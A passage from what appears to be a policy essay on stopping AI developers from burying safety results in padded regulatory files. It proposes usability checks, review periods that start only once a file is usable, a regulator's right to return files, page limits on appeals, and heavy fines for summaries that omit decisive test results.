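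Wagner also mentions "consumer confusion audits", which test whether customers have understood a company. A regulator could run a similar check on a safety file by giving two officials who have not seen it two hours each to establish whether any result exceeded the developer's limits and to find the supporting pages. If they could not answer confidently either way, the regulator would treat the file as unusable. The padded version would probably fail this check despite its neat index, and nobody would have to prove what the lawyers intended.

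Starting the review period only when the file is usable would remove the advantage of filing three days before a deadline. EU merger control already works somewhat like this. If a notification is incomplete in an important respect, it takes effect only when the Commission has the missing information, and the rules treat misleading information as incomplete. A later start would not delay an AI release under the American state laws, which require no approval before release, or under the EU Code, whose signatories can release a model on the day its Model Report arrives. Legislators would have to prohibit release until the review period ended, which is a much bigger step than regulating the file. Without such a law, the AI Office could still argue that an unusable Model Report counts as late.

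A right to return the file would work without a ban on early release, but less effectively. The regulator could send back a file that had broken page references, many duplicates or no index, or that failed the two-hour check. This is close to the case management that Learner recommended. It would add almost no work for a careful developer, but a company with few staff might lose weeks over faults that had no bearing on safety.

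Officials could abuse these powers too. The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, responding to Wagner in The Regulatory Review, notes that agencies manipulate timing to protect their own interests. An official avoiding a hard decision could keep finding small faults in a file. The regulator should therefore have about five working days to return a file and should have to list all the file's faults at once.

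A developer's appeal against a returned file also needs a page limit, because without one the developer could flood the reviewer again. Wagner describes how the tobacco lobby designed the Data Quality Act, which lets interested parties file any number of complaints, of any length, about information that American agencies use.

The most serious danger is that developers will leave things out. A developer that deleted the 24% would have a shorter file that passed the formal checks, and it could tell critics that the regulator had asked for brevity. It would have lied in the signed statement, but officials might never find out. The flooded file at least still contains the proof of what the company knew, on page 4,280.

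Limits on length should apply only to the summary and the main text. The developer should keep its full records in a data room, with a list of every planned test and its outcome. If an official later finds a decisive result in those records that the summary left out, the developer should face the largest fine available. A developer whose summary was accurate should not be fined for the length of its records.
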